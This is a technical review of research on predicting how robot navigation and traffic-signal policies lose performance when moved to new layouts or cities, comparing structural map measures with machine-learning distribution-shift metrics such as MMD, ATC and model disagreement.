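With robots, researchers can choose the upbringing. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues did this with four programs that generate floor plans:

- Sparse maps are open spaces with scattered obstacles.
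- Mazes have corridors that meet at right angles. The program starts with a maze that has no loops, then removes some of the walls.
- Graph maps have corridors that meet at irregular angles.
- Tile maps fit small pieces together by rules about which pieces can be neighbors. They come in four styles: scattered obstacles, labyrinth, warehouse and cavern.

The researchers trained one specialist policy on each kind of map and a fifth policy on an equal mix of all four. All five had the same network design and trained for 100 million steps. The simulated robot, 32 cm long and 24 cm wide, had a laser scanner and received the direction and distance to its goal, but it had no map. The researchers tested each policy on 1,000 new maps of each kind, giving the robot about 51 seconds per map to reach the goal. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three separately trained copies of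 each policy.

| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tile | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Every kind of map has its own specialist to compare with, so the transfer loss, given here in percentage points, is easy to calculate.

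| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 71.8 | 47.3 | 42.9 |
| Maze | 14.9 | 0 | 31.4 | 51.5 |
| Graph | 5.9 | 24.2 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Tile | 0.8 | 16.2 | 3.4 | 0 |
| All four | 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The sparse specialist's success rate falls from 99.5% on its own maps to 3.3% in mazes, a generalization gap of 96.2 points. The maze specialist succeeds 75.1% of the time in mazes, so 24.4 points of the gap reflect difficulty and the other 71.8 are transfer loss. On sparse maps, the maze specialist succeeds 84.6% of the time, a transfer loss of 14.9 points compared with the sparse specialist. This loss doesn't show up in the maze specialist's generalization gap, which is negative because sparse maps are easier and it does 9.5 points better on them than in mazes.

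A symmetric distance gives the same forecast in both directions between sparse maps and mazes, but the losses are 71.8 points one way and 14.9 the other. The best single forecast is the midpoint, about 43 points, which is off by 28 points each way. Even with the right midpoint for each of the six pairs of map types, the forecasts would be off by an average of 16 points and would account for only about a quarter of the variation among the twelve losses.

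Much of this asymmetry is consistent with the four-part formula of Zhou and colleagues, in which some environments produce better policies than others. Giving each kind of map a single score for training quality accounts for about 89% of the variation in the differences between directions. Tile maps score highest and sparse maps lowest, 28 points behind. But this fits three free parameters to only six differences. The scores also come from the transfer results, so they couldn't have been calculated from the maps in advance.

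The sparse and maze specialists failed for different reasons. The sparse specialist crashed in 96.7% of maze runs because it drove straight at the goal instead of going around the walls. The maze specialist had learned to move fast in corridors, and when there were no walls near the goal, it overshot and circled until time ran out. It timed out in 40.7% of runs on tile maps. Comparing the maps might have been enough to predict the crashes, since sparse maps have no long walls to go around, but the circling would have been much harder to predict.

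A novelty score based on coverage would explain some of these results. Tile maps include open areas, corridors and scattered obstacles, and the tile specialist lost only 0.8 points on sparse maps and 3.4 on graph maps. But it lost 16.2 points in mazes, even though one of its four training styles was a labyrinth. That style made up only a quarter of its training and may have had fewer dead ends than the mazes.

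Jestel and colleagues' experiment provides strong evidence that layout affects transfer, but it doesn't test whether any structural measure would have predicted the losses, because they compared maps by type and didn't score their structure. The 4,000 test maps make each success rate precise, but they cover only four types of map. Gap width may also have contributed to the losses. The gaps between obstacles ranged from 0.5 to 1.25 meters in sparse maps and mazes, while the graph maps had no gaps narrower than 0.7 meters.

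The policy trained on all four kinds did about as well as each specialist on that specialist's own maps, although it had only about a quarter as much practice on them. Mixed training therefore removed almost all the transfer loss. The policy still failed in nearly a quarter of the mazes, so that remaining shortfall is due to the mazes' difficulty. Its test maps came from the same four programs as its training maps, so these results don't show how it would do on a fifth kind.

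The researchers also ran some of the policies on a real robot. The policy trained on all four kinds reached its goal in an arena cluttered with tables, traffic cones and footballs. In a maze-like course, it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. The sparse specialist crashed into the dividing wall.

### When harder training helps

The maze specialist did worse on sparse maps than a policy trained on them, but training on hard layouts doesn't always have this effect. In *DIGIMON*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) divided the BARN obstacle courses into easy, medium and difficult ones. They trained programs on one level and tested them on new courses at all three. The programs adjusted the settings of the classical DWA planner while it drove the robot. The success rates below, in percent, are for an existing method called APPLR.

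| Trained on | Easy | Medium | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 71.8 | 44.7 | 25.0 |
| Medium | 90.6 | 84.7 | 56.3 |
| Difficult | 92.9 | 75.3 | 58.8 |

The program trained on easy courses had a transfer loss of about 34 points on difficult ones. The program trained on difficult courses had a transfer loss of −21 points on easy ones, meaning it scored 21 points higher than the program trained on easy courses. The percentages are consistent with only 80 or 85 runs each, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but these two are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

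This result probably differs from the maze result because even the difficult BARN courses, which come from the same generator as the easy ones, have some open stretches. A robot that practices on them learns to handle both open and tight stretches. A maze has no open spaces, so the maze specialist never learned to stop at a goal without walls nearby. If this is right, an owner who can train on only one kind of layout should choose one that includes the situations found in the others, even if it isn't the hardest.

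The training method also affected the loss. Feng and colleagues developed a version of the program that starts some practice runs where the robot had previously changed direction sharply, a sign that it was having trouble. With this version, the transfer loss from easy to difficult courses was 20 points instead of 34. The difference between the two sets of courses was the same in both cases, so no measure of the courses alone could have predicted both losses.

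### The same maps with a planner or a different speed

Jestel and colleagues ran another experiment in which the robot could use a map. A standard path-finding program, A*, planned a route to the goal and gave the policy the directions of the next five half-meter stretches. Another version had no route but had a memory, which could help it recognize a dead end it had already tried. All the learned policies in this experiment trained on all four kinds of map. They also received rewards for progress along the planned route, even those that couldn't see it, so the right baseline is this experiment's 90.2% rather than the 91.5% above.

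The researchers also tested a simple controller with no learned parts. It steers toward a point half a meter ahead on the planned route, at a speed that doesn't vary with the surroundings. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Controller | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 99.7 | 70.3 | 97.4 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Learned, with memory | 98.7 | 81.0 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
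| Learned, with planned route | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Simple, 1.0 m/s | 99.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 92.5 | 96.8 |
| Simple, 1.5 m/s | 97.6 | 34.0 | 68.1 | 46.8 | 61.7 |
| Simple, 2.0 m/s | 83.4 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 24.9 |

The learned policy's success rate differed by 29 points between the easiest and hardest kinds of map when it had no route, and by 2 points when it had one. How much a map's structure affects success therefore depends partly on the agent, as the tests of DRL-DCLP with and without a planner also suggested. Memory provided some of the same benefit as a route, raising success in mazes by about 11 points, but it didn't help once the policy had a route.

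Speed had an even larger effect. The simple controller succeeded in 96.8% of mazes at 1 meter per second and in 0.8% at 2 meters per second, because it couldn't slow down for tight passages and sharp turns. Its hardest kind of layout changed from tile maps at the lower speed to mazes at the higher speed. The controller was never trained, so the novelty of a layout can't explain these changes. The learned policies could go up to 3 meters per second and had learned when to slow down.

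These experiments show that a planned route can remove most of the difficulty of a maze. The researchers didn't give routes to the four specialists, so it's unclear whether a route would also remove the transfer loss. A route might have kept the sparse specialist from driving straight into walls. It seems less likely to have stopped the maze specialist from overshooting its goals, since a policy that is given the goal's location can still arrive too fast.

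### New walls and new destinations

*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) introduces Labyrinth, a navigation benchmark that can change the walls, the start and the goal separately, so the trip can change while the layout stays the same. An agent sees a picture of the whole maze, including its own position and the goal, and moves one square at a time. It learns from recordings of shortest routes. Each of the two larger maze sizes has 100 mazes for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, with no maze repeated. The smallest size has 32 in each set.

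Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six imitation-learning methods on mazes where the start is always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. They then tested the methods on new mazes with the same start and goal, and on the training mazes with either a new start or both a new start and a new goal. The table gives the highest success rate any method reached in each test, so it overstates how well the methods did as a group.

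| Test | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | 69% | 50% | 75% |
| New walls | 66% | 68% | 5% |
| New start | 72% | 50% | 80% |
| New start and goal | 31% | 21% | 0% |

New walls made little difference in the smallest mazes, where different mazes often share the same route. In the largest, the best success rate fell from 75% on the training mazes to 5% on the test mazes. The same program generates both sets, so they should be equally difficult on average, and nearly all of this drop is transfer loss. But the two sets should also have similar average numbers of dead ends and similar orientation entropy, so a novelty score based on those averages would be close to zero and would not predict the loss.

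The size of the loss depended heavily on how well the agent had been trained. Behavioral cloning, the simplest of the six methods, learns to copy the recorded move in each position. It solved only 2% of the new 5 × 5 mazes. Ten times as much training raised this to 34%, and a larger network raised it to 53%. Both of these agents solved every training maze, so the one with the larger network still had a gap of 47 points between training mazes and new ones. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that it had become better at recognizing patterns of walls without learning how to find a route.

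The tests with familiar walls are an even bigger problem for structural measures. Moving the start did no harm, perhaps because every other starting square is nearer to the goal's corner. Moving both the start and the goal reduced every method's success to zero in the 5 × 5 mazes. A route from the lower left to the upper right consists mostly of moves up and to the right, so an agent can do fairly well by favoring those moves, but this habit fails when the goal is elsewhere. The walls are the same as in training, so any measure computed from the walls alone would give a novelty of zero. To be useful for these agents, a predictor would also have to compare the trips they will make with the trips in training.

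Part of the problem is that 100 mazes is a small training set. Jestel and colleagues ran 4,096 simulations at once and generated new maps about 100 times during training, so their policies may have practiced on hundreds of thousands of maps. Three of their four specialists succeeded on more than 93% of new maps of their own kind. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including what the agents could see and how they learned, but the comparison suggests that the number of training layouts matters as well as their type.

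Developers of household agents have taken the same approach. Jestel and colleagues cite ProcTHOR, a 2022 project that trained agents in 10,000 computer-generated houses and achieved the best results at the time on several benchmarks. This is a good reason to train in many houses, but an average benchmark score doesn't show whether the agents did worse in houses with unfamiliar layouts, or which differences between houses hurt their performance. Showing this would require a separate score for each house and measures of its floor plan.

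### Traffic signals moved between cities

Traffic signal studies test learned controllers on real street networks with simulated traffic. The controller decides which movements get a green light at each intersection, and the studies measure how much longer drivers wait if it was trained in another city.

A learned traffic-signal controller can fail to transfer to a new intersection for reasons unrelated to layout. If the controller outputs a numbered signal phase, "phase 2" may let left-turning cars through at one intersection and cars going straight at another. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026) proposes having the learned network score each individual movement, such as a left turn from the north, and having a fixed program add up the scores of the movements that each local phase allows. The paper tests this on particular families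 of simulated road networks and doesn't claim that the results establish transfer to road networks in general.

Zhu and Tan (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, left even less for the learned policy to decide. Their controller combines two existing rules, one based on the number of vehicles waiting and the other on how long vehicles have taken to travel along the street. The policy only sets the weight of each rule, and the combined rule chooses the signal phase. They trained a policy on a network of 45 intersections in Qinzhou, China, and ran it without further training on 28 intersections in Lianyungang, where they also ran a policy trained there.

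| Controller in Lianyungang | Average delay per vehicle |
|---|---|
| Queue rule alone | 191.9 s |
| Travel-time rule alone | 172.2 s |
| Learned weights from Qinzhou | 167.4 s |
| Learned weights from Lianyungang | 163.4 s |

The transferred policy's delay was only 2.4% longer than the local policy's. The loss was small partly because even poorly chosen weights give a mixture of two reasonable rules. Without any learning, the better rule had an average delay of 172.2 seconds. Local training reduced this by 8.7 seconds and the transferred policy by 4.8, only about 54% as much. The 2.4% and 54% figures are uncertain because the 4-second difference between the two policies is only slightly larger than the typical variation between simulation runs.

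*SelectLight* (2026) tested traffic-signal policies trained in a simulation of Lianyungang on a simulation of Shanghai's Jiading district, and vice versa. Both networks had 28 controlled intersections. In the SelectLight system, a planning program uses traffic predictions to produce up to 25 possible signal plans for an intersection, and a learned policy chooses one. Compared with the same method trained in the target city, total queueing time was 8.1% higher when policies moved from Lianyungang to Jiading and 2.7% higher when they moved from Jiading to Lianyungang.

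The researchers also tested two methods that directly decide when to change the signal. The smaller of their two losses was 16.1% from Lianyungang to Jiading and 29.4% in the opposite direction. The method that lost 16.1% therefore lost at least 29.4% in the opposite direction, so its harder direction was the reverse of SelectLight's. If this result is reliable, even a distance that depends on direction couldn't rank the two directions correctly for both this method and SelectLight. But the researchers completed only one final training run per method in each city, so an unusually good or bad run could have produced the reversal.

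SelectLight's transfer losses were larger than its gains from learning. Its locally trained policies reduced queueing by less than 2% compared with the best controller without a learned policy, which also predicts traffic but chooses the plan with the shortest expected delay. The transfer losses were 2.7% and 8.1%, so an operator who couldn't train on site would have done slightly better without the learned policy.

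It is also unclear how much of the loss came from the streets, because the traffic also differed. About 6,350 vehicles entered Lianyungang per hour and about 4,840 entered Jiading, although Jiading's intersections were busier on average. In a separate test, the researchers doubled the traffic on the same Lianyungang streets, a change to which a structural measure would have given a novelty of zero. The policy trained on normal traffic lost 9.7%, more than it lost by moving to Jiading, and the two direct methods lost 26.2% and 67.1%.

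Some systems are designed to take traffic into account when choosing which policy to transfer. *Enhancing Traffic Signal Control through Model-based Reinforcement Learning and Policy Reuse* (2025) trains each policy together with a model that predicts how traffic will respond to the signals. It uses these models to estimate how similar a new task is to each old one, then starts further training from the most similar task's policy. The tests covered three types of road network and eight sets of traffic data. This similarity estimate can reflect both the road layout and the traffic, but calculating it requires traffic data from the new city as well as a map.

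Researchers could separate the effects of streets and traffic by running the same total traffic through many street networks, training a policy on each, and testing every policy on every network. With 20 networks, this would take 20 training runs and give 380 transfer losses to compare with differences in the maps. Each network would appear in 38 of those losses, so they wouldn't be independent, and a fair test would have to hold out whole networks. This would still be far more informative than moving a policy between two cities, which provides only one pair of maps.

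## How machine-learning measures of distribution shift compare

A distribution-shift metric measures how far the data an agent meets in use differ from its training data, so it can reflect traffic, lighting and furniture as well as layout. For example, doubling the traffic in Lianyungang hurt a signal controller more than moving it to another city did. Traffic counts would have shown that increase, but a street map wouldn't have. However, somebody usually has to collect data in the new place before the metric can be used.

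Most of these methods come from image classification, where the aim is to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled images. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) divides them into those that use the model's outputs, those that measure the distance between the old and new data, and those that rely on a proxy such as agreement between several models.

### Distances between data sets

To compare images, researchers usually run each one through a trained neural network and compare the resulting lists of numbers, called features. Comparing the raw images is rarely useful because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel.

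The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity kernel k, like the one described earlier for comparing cities:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random items from the old data, y and y′ are random items from the new data, and E is the average. If the two data sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. In the earlier example, half the corridors in the training building were 1 meter wide and half were 3 meters wide, while all the corridors in the new building were 2 meters wide. With ℓ = 1 meter, MMD² is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 ≈ 0.35. With ℓ = 10 meters, MMD² is less than 0.0001, so the choice of ℓ can make the same change look large or negligible.

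The Fréchet distance needs no kernel. It summarizes each data set by the mean μ of its features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary, separately and together:

F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, F² is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For the corridors, this is 0² + 1² = 1. The distance is quick to compute, but it is zero whenever the means and covariances match, so it would not distinguish the training building from one whose corridor widths followed a bell curve with a mean of 2 meters and a standard deviation of 1 meter.

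Optimal transport, the method behind the Wasserstein distance, avoids this problem by matching individual old images to new ones:

W = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

γᵢⱼ is the share of the data that pairs old image i with new image j, and every image must be fully matched. The calculation is slow for large data sets, and with many features it takes a great many images to get a reliable answer.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If its error on withheld images is ε, with equal numbers of each kind, the distance is

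A = 2(1 − 2ε)

This is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. The justification for using it comes from a bound that the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For a classifier h that performs the actual task, such as detecting doors, the bound is

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½D + λ

Two classifiers of the same type as h may disagree more often in one environment than in the other. D is twice the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new environments that any single classifier of that type can achieve. Since D is hard to compute, researchers usually substitute A.

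Suppose a robot's door detector is wrong 5% of the time in its old offices, a classifier that separates office photos from hospital photos is wrong 40% of the time, and λ is 3%. Then A is 0.4, and the bound on the detector's error in the hospital is 5 + 20 + 3 = 28%. But if the hospital has green walls and the offices had white ones, the classifier can separate the photos without error. A is then 2 and the bound is over 100%, even if the detector ignores wall color. This happens partly because A is used in place of D, which would stay small if every detector of that type ignored color.

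λ is a more basic problem, since measuring it requires correct answers from the new place. If frosted glass doors were always locked in the offices and are never locked in the hospital, no detector that works from appearance can be right in both, and unlabeled photos won't reveal this. The bound also applies to a fixed collection of images, whereas a robot that takes a wrong turn changes what its camera records next.

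### Feature distances and accuracy in IDDA

*IDDA* (Alberti, Tavera and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart sets of simulated driving images were and how much accuracy models lost when trained on one set and tested on another. The data set has over a million images from 105 scenarios, which combine seven towns, three kinds of weather and five vehicles. The task is semantic segmentation, or labeling every pixel as road, sidewalk, vehicle and so on. For each class, the score is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that belong to it according to either the model or the correct labels. The average over classes, here in percent, is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

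The researchers ran 500 images from each scenario through a network trained on ordinary photographs and reduced the results to 50 features. They calculated the Euclidean and cosine distances between the average features, and also the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger when two distributions overlap less. They tested three changes: from a sports car to a jeep, from a clear sunset to heavy rain at noon, and from a town to the countryside. The accuracy figures below are for DeepLab V2, the only network they also trained in the new scenarios.

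| | Viewpoint | Weather | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.76 | 5.66 | 6.46 |
| Cosine distance | 0.26 | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Transferred network, mIoU | 62.6 | 40.2 | 21.7 |
| Locally trained network, mIoU | 79.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Transfer loss, points | 16.5 | 38.1 | 56.4 |

The locally trained networks scored about the same in all three new scenarios, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. The Euclidean and Bhattacharyya distances ranked the three losses correctly, while the cosine distance put weather ahead of city. This isn't strong evidence for any of the distances, because a random ranking of three changes would be right one time in six.

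The loss also depended on the training method. Alberti and colleagues tested domain adaptation, in which a network also uses unlabeled images from the new scenario during training. The best of these networks, DISE, scored 5.5 points below the locally trained DeepLab V2 after the viewpoint change, 6.4 after the weather change and 31.3 after the city change. With DISE, the gap for weather was only slightly larger than the gap for viewpoint, although the Euclidean distance for weather was twice as large.

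In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on one of two sets of simulated images and tested them on four collections of real driving images. One training set showed towns from a car in clear weather, and the other showed the countryside from a jeep or a bus in the rain. DeepLab V2 did better on all four collections when trained on the first set, so a useful distance should put that set closer to the real images every time. The Euclidean distance did so for three collections, the cosine distance for two and the Bhattacharyya distance for one. Together they were correct in 6 of 12 cases, no better than chance. One possible reason is that the first set covered six towns and the second only one, and a distance between averages doesn't account for variety.

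The city change also caused a mistake related to layout. In towns, most of the networks had learned that a sidewalk lies between the buildings and the road, so in the countryside they labeled the ground beside the road as sidewalk. None of the street-network measures described earlier would have helped predict this, because they don't include what lies beside a road.

### Estimates from the model's own outputs

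A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. The simplest estimate of its accuracy on new images is its average confidence on them. This estimate is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident, so researchers correct it with labeled images from the old environment that they withheld from training.

- Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Researchers choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the old images.
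- Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the overconfidence measured on the old images from the average confidence on the new ones.
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold so that the share of old images above it equals the accuracy on those images. The estimate is the share of new images above the same threshold.

Suppose a door detector is right on 90 of 100 withheld office photos, with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence on hospital photos is 88%. Using average confidence alone, the estimated accuracy in the hospital is 88%. DoC lowers it to 88 − (95 − 90) = 83%. For ATC, suppose 90 of the office photos have a confidence above 80%, but only 70 of 100 hospital photos do. The estimate is then 70%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies a threshold to a score that combines the predictions of two models,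 rather than to confidence.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on 197 shifts. On average, ATC's estimates were off by 4.4 percentage points, temperature scaling's by 7.3 and DoC's by 10.4. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points. However, 190 of the shifts were artificial corruptions of small photographs, such as added noise. The other seven were collections of skin images from other institutions, which are more like moving an agent to a new building.

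The errors were much larger when the mix of classes changed. In one test, Li and colleagues kept only the two classes that had been rarest in training. The existing methods were then off by 27.0 points on average, and the versions with separate settings for each class by 21.7.

Li and colleagues also note that it is impossible in general to determine accuracy from unlabeled data without further assumptions. Two hospitals could produce identical photos even though the frosted doors are locked in one and unlocked in the other. Any method that uses only the photos would give the same estimate for both, so at least one estimate would be wrong. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample from the new place.

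Disagreement between two classifiers sets a minimum on their average error. When they disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of images, their average error is at least 10%. They can also agree and both be wrong, because models trained on the same offices may make the same mistake. A 2023 method called Dis² tries to allow for this by training a second model to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. *ODD* (2025) refines the method by discouraging disagreement where the old and new data overlap. Its accuracy estimates were closer to the true values than those of Dis², but slightly fewer of them were safe, meaning no higher than the true accuracy. Far more were safe than with earlier methods such as ATC.

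An accurate estimate for single images may still poorly predict how often a robot completes its trips. Suppose a robot must choose correctly at ten junctions to complete a trip. If it is right 98% of the time at each junction, it completes 82% of its trips, but at 94% it completes only 54%. An error of 4 points in estimated accuracy per junction, typical of ATC in Li and colleagues' tests, thus becomes an error of 28 points in the estimated completion rate. In addition, many policies output a speed and a steering angle instead of a choice among labeled options, so they have no class probabilities to average.

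### Measures made for policies

Majumdar and colleagues' method, which predicts failure rates from edited photographs, doesn't require class probabilities. Like ATC, it uses familiar data to set a threshold. It flags an image if the policy network's internal representation of it is too far from those of the nearest familiar images. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions, so the researchers chose the threshold to flag about 35% of normal images.

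The researchers checked these predictions with more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, covering twelve changes to lighting, background, nearby objects and table height. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. With only about 20 trials per condition, even perfect predictions could differ from the measured success rates by about 9 points on average, so the first policy's 10-point error is close to the lowest the experiment could have shown. The researchers also collected about an hour of training data in each of the three conditions where they predicted the first policy would do worst. Retraining on these data raised its success rate in those conditions by a factor of two to seven.

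The method works before anyone enters the new environment, if someone can describe the change well enough to edit it into a photograph. But it can't detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as heavier objects. The researchers also used only the first image of each run, which is reasonable for a robot arm with the whole table in view, but a delivery robot's first image wouldn't show a blocked corridor around the corner.

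If an expert can demonstrate the task in the new conditions, researchers can compare the policy's actions with the expert's without running the policy. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) uses this comparison to rank versions of a policy, concentrating on critical parts of the task. In simulations with objects outside the area used in training, its error measure had a rank correlation of −0.88 with success (larger errors went with less success), compared with −0.77 for the ordinary error averaged over the whole task. For unfamiliar skills, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.36. These correlations show how well the measure can rank policies for one set of conditions, but not how well it predicts where a single policy will fail.

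Another option is to run the policy a few times and test whether it is doing worse than it should. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, begin by training a policy with a guaranteed limit on its average cost, where 0 is success and 1 is failure. If the policy's average cost in m training environments is C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost in new environments of the same kind is at most

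B = C + √{[D₂ + ln(2√m/(δ/2)³)]/(2m)}

D₂ measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. The robot then runs in n new environments. If its average cost exceeds B by τ, the p-value for the hypothesis that these environments are no worse than the training ones is at most exp(−2nτ²). For a robot arm trained to pick up mugs, B was 0.1. If the arm failed with its first two bowls, τ would be 0.9 and the p-value would be at most exp(−2 × 2 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.04. In the experiments, the method detected the change after four bowls in simulation and three in the real world.

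Unlike the distances between data sets, this test ignores changes that have little effect on performance. In one simulation, Farid and colleagues rearranged obstacles in a way that hardly affected how well a drone performed. Two standard detectors based on the network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets as unfamiliar, while their test flagged 0.1%. It also detected strong wind in trials with a real drone, which no method based on the drone's depth images could have done.

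The test can't detect anything until the robot fails, so it can't help an owner decide whether to send the robot in. Like any trial run, it also can't distinguish a new kind of environment from a difficult one. The guarantee also requires many training environments. With δ = 0.01, the margin that the formula adds to C is at least 0.03 for 10,000 environments but at least 0.31 for 100. A company with 100 training buildings could therefore miss a large drop in performance.

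At the opposite extreme, *Leveraging weights signals* (Moulin and Elbers, 2025) uses only the weights of an agent's network to predict how well the agent will generalize. Moulin and Elbers trained many agents on simple mazes from the Minigrid suite and 3,000 on levels of CoinRun, a platform game. They scored each agent by its average reward over 500 or 1,000 unfamiliar levels, then trained two kinds of predictor. One treats the weights as an image, and the other uses summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as variance and percentiles.

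| | Minigrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as an image, correlation with score | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Summary statistics, correlation with score | 0.885 | 0.568 |

The better predictor accounts for about 89% of the variation between agents in Minigrid but only 32% in CoinRun. More importantly, it gives each agent a single score, averaged over all the unfamiliar levels. That score might help an owner decide which robot to buy, but it would be the same for every building. The predictor estimates the policy-quality part of the four-part formula from Zhou and colleagues, but not the difficulty of the new environment or its mismatch with training.

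### Four changes to an environment

The table compares these methods with structural measures. "Before entry" means before anyone has collected data in the new place.

| Measure | Data needed | Usable before entry? | Accounts for the agent? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural measures | Maps of the new and training environments | Yes | Only through its training maps | Appearance, traffic, the agent's habits |
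| Distances between data sets | Unlabeled images from both | Only if recordings already exist | Only if the features come from its own network | Whether a difference matters |
| Confidence (DoC, ATC) | Labeled old images, unlabeled new ones | Only if recordings already exist | Yes | Confident mistakes |
| Agreement between models | The same, plus a second model | Only if recordings already exist | Yes | Mistakes the models share |
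| Edited photographs | Old images and a description of the change | Yes | Yes | Anything the images don't show |
| Task-driven detection | Scores from runs on site | No | Yes | Small losses, and the cause of any loss |
| Prediction from weights | Many trained agents with known scores | Yes | Yes | All differences between new places |

New paint is the change that an image-based distance most easily detects and most easily exaggerates. Structural novelty is zero because the floor plan is the same. Zero is correct for a robot that steers by laser, and perhaps for one whose developers varied the colors in its training images. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports that changing the brightness of the lights had little effect on how well robot policies picked up objects, probably for a similar reason. But changing the background color did hurt Majumdar and colleagues' policies, so zero would have been wrong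 for them. The distance inside the policy's own network is the most promising measure here, because a network that has learned to ignore color should place the old and new images close together.

A mirrored map is harder to detect. Most structural measures ignore the difference between left and right, and image features may miss it too. Developers often train general-purpose vision networks on randomly flipped images, which teaches the networks to treat an image and its reflection alike. The drone that always began with a right turn might be just as confident on the mirrored track, since each gate would look much like the ones it trained on. Task-driven detection would detect the problem only after the drone had crashed once or twice.

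Blocking one corridor barely changes the images overall. If a floor has 150 stretches of corridor and a camera records each of them equally, only 1 image in 150 shows anything new. Even the best possible classifier would have an error of at least 49.7% when separating the old images from the new ones, so A would be about 0.01. The average confidence would hardly change either. A measure based on the map is clearly better here, provided that it compares routes.

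Both kinds of measure would probably show a difference for a city with an irregular street plan. The image distance would also depend on the buildings, the trees and the weather on the day of recording, so a large value wouldn't show that the streets were the cause. Orientation entropy measures only the streets, but it can overstate how unfamiliar they are, as in the earlier example of a city made of nine grids at different angles. That city's right-angled junctions would look familiar in camera images, so the image distance might predict the agent's performance better there.

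### The missing head-to-head test

A search found no study that compares map-based structural measures with distribution-shift metrics on the same navigation agents. *Beyond End-Task Success* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) comes closest. It studies a simulated robot arm that chooses a stored experience to reuse in each new scene. The arm either replays the recorded movement or uses a policy trained on that experience. Pathak and Krishna ran every experience in every scene, about 114,500 runs in all, so they also knew how the arm would have done with the experiences it didn't choose.

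One study matched experience to scenes by visual distance, using five kinds of image features, and by two structural scores, the positions of objects and the clearance along the arm's path. For the learned policies, visual distance predicted well which pairings would succeed. A random successful pairing had a smaller visual distance than a random failed one 85% to 96% of the time when the scene's appearance changed, and 70% to 91% of the time when its layout changed. Guessing would give 50%.

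Visual distance was much worse at choosing among experiences for the same scene. With a library of 50 recorded movements, four of the five kinds of features did no better than guessing. Pathak and Krishna explain that a hard scene is hard for every candidate, so a measure can predict success well across scenes without showing which candidate suits a particular scene. For the learned policies, differences between scenes accounted for 71% to 81% of the variation in success.

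This is similar, but not identical, to the distinction between difficulty and novelty. Pathak and Krishna define a scene's difficulty by the average success of the candidates in the library. A scene that was unfamiliar to all of them would therefore count as difficult, even if a policy trained there would usually succeed in it. They also tested only three learned policies at a time, and their structural scores describe a tabletop, not a building. The paper combines the results for the structural and visual scores, so it doesn't show which kind of measure is better.

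A decisive test could use the map generators from *Beyond Specialization*. Researchers would train ten policies of the same design on different mixtures of layouts, then run each policy 100 times in each of 40 new buildings, for a total of 40,000 runs. They would also train a policy in each new building to measure transfer loss as well as success. Some of the buildings should be copies of others with a single change, such as new paint, a mirrored plan or a blocked corridor. The robot in *Beyond Specialization* steered by laser, so testing the effect of paint would require a simulator with cameras.

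Before running the policies, the researchers would compute the structural distances from the maps. They would then send a scripted robot along a fixed route through every building to record images, so that all the distribution-shift metrics used the same data. Each measure would have to predict results in withheld buildings better than route length does, including all buildings of one type.

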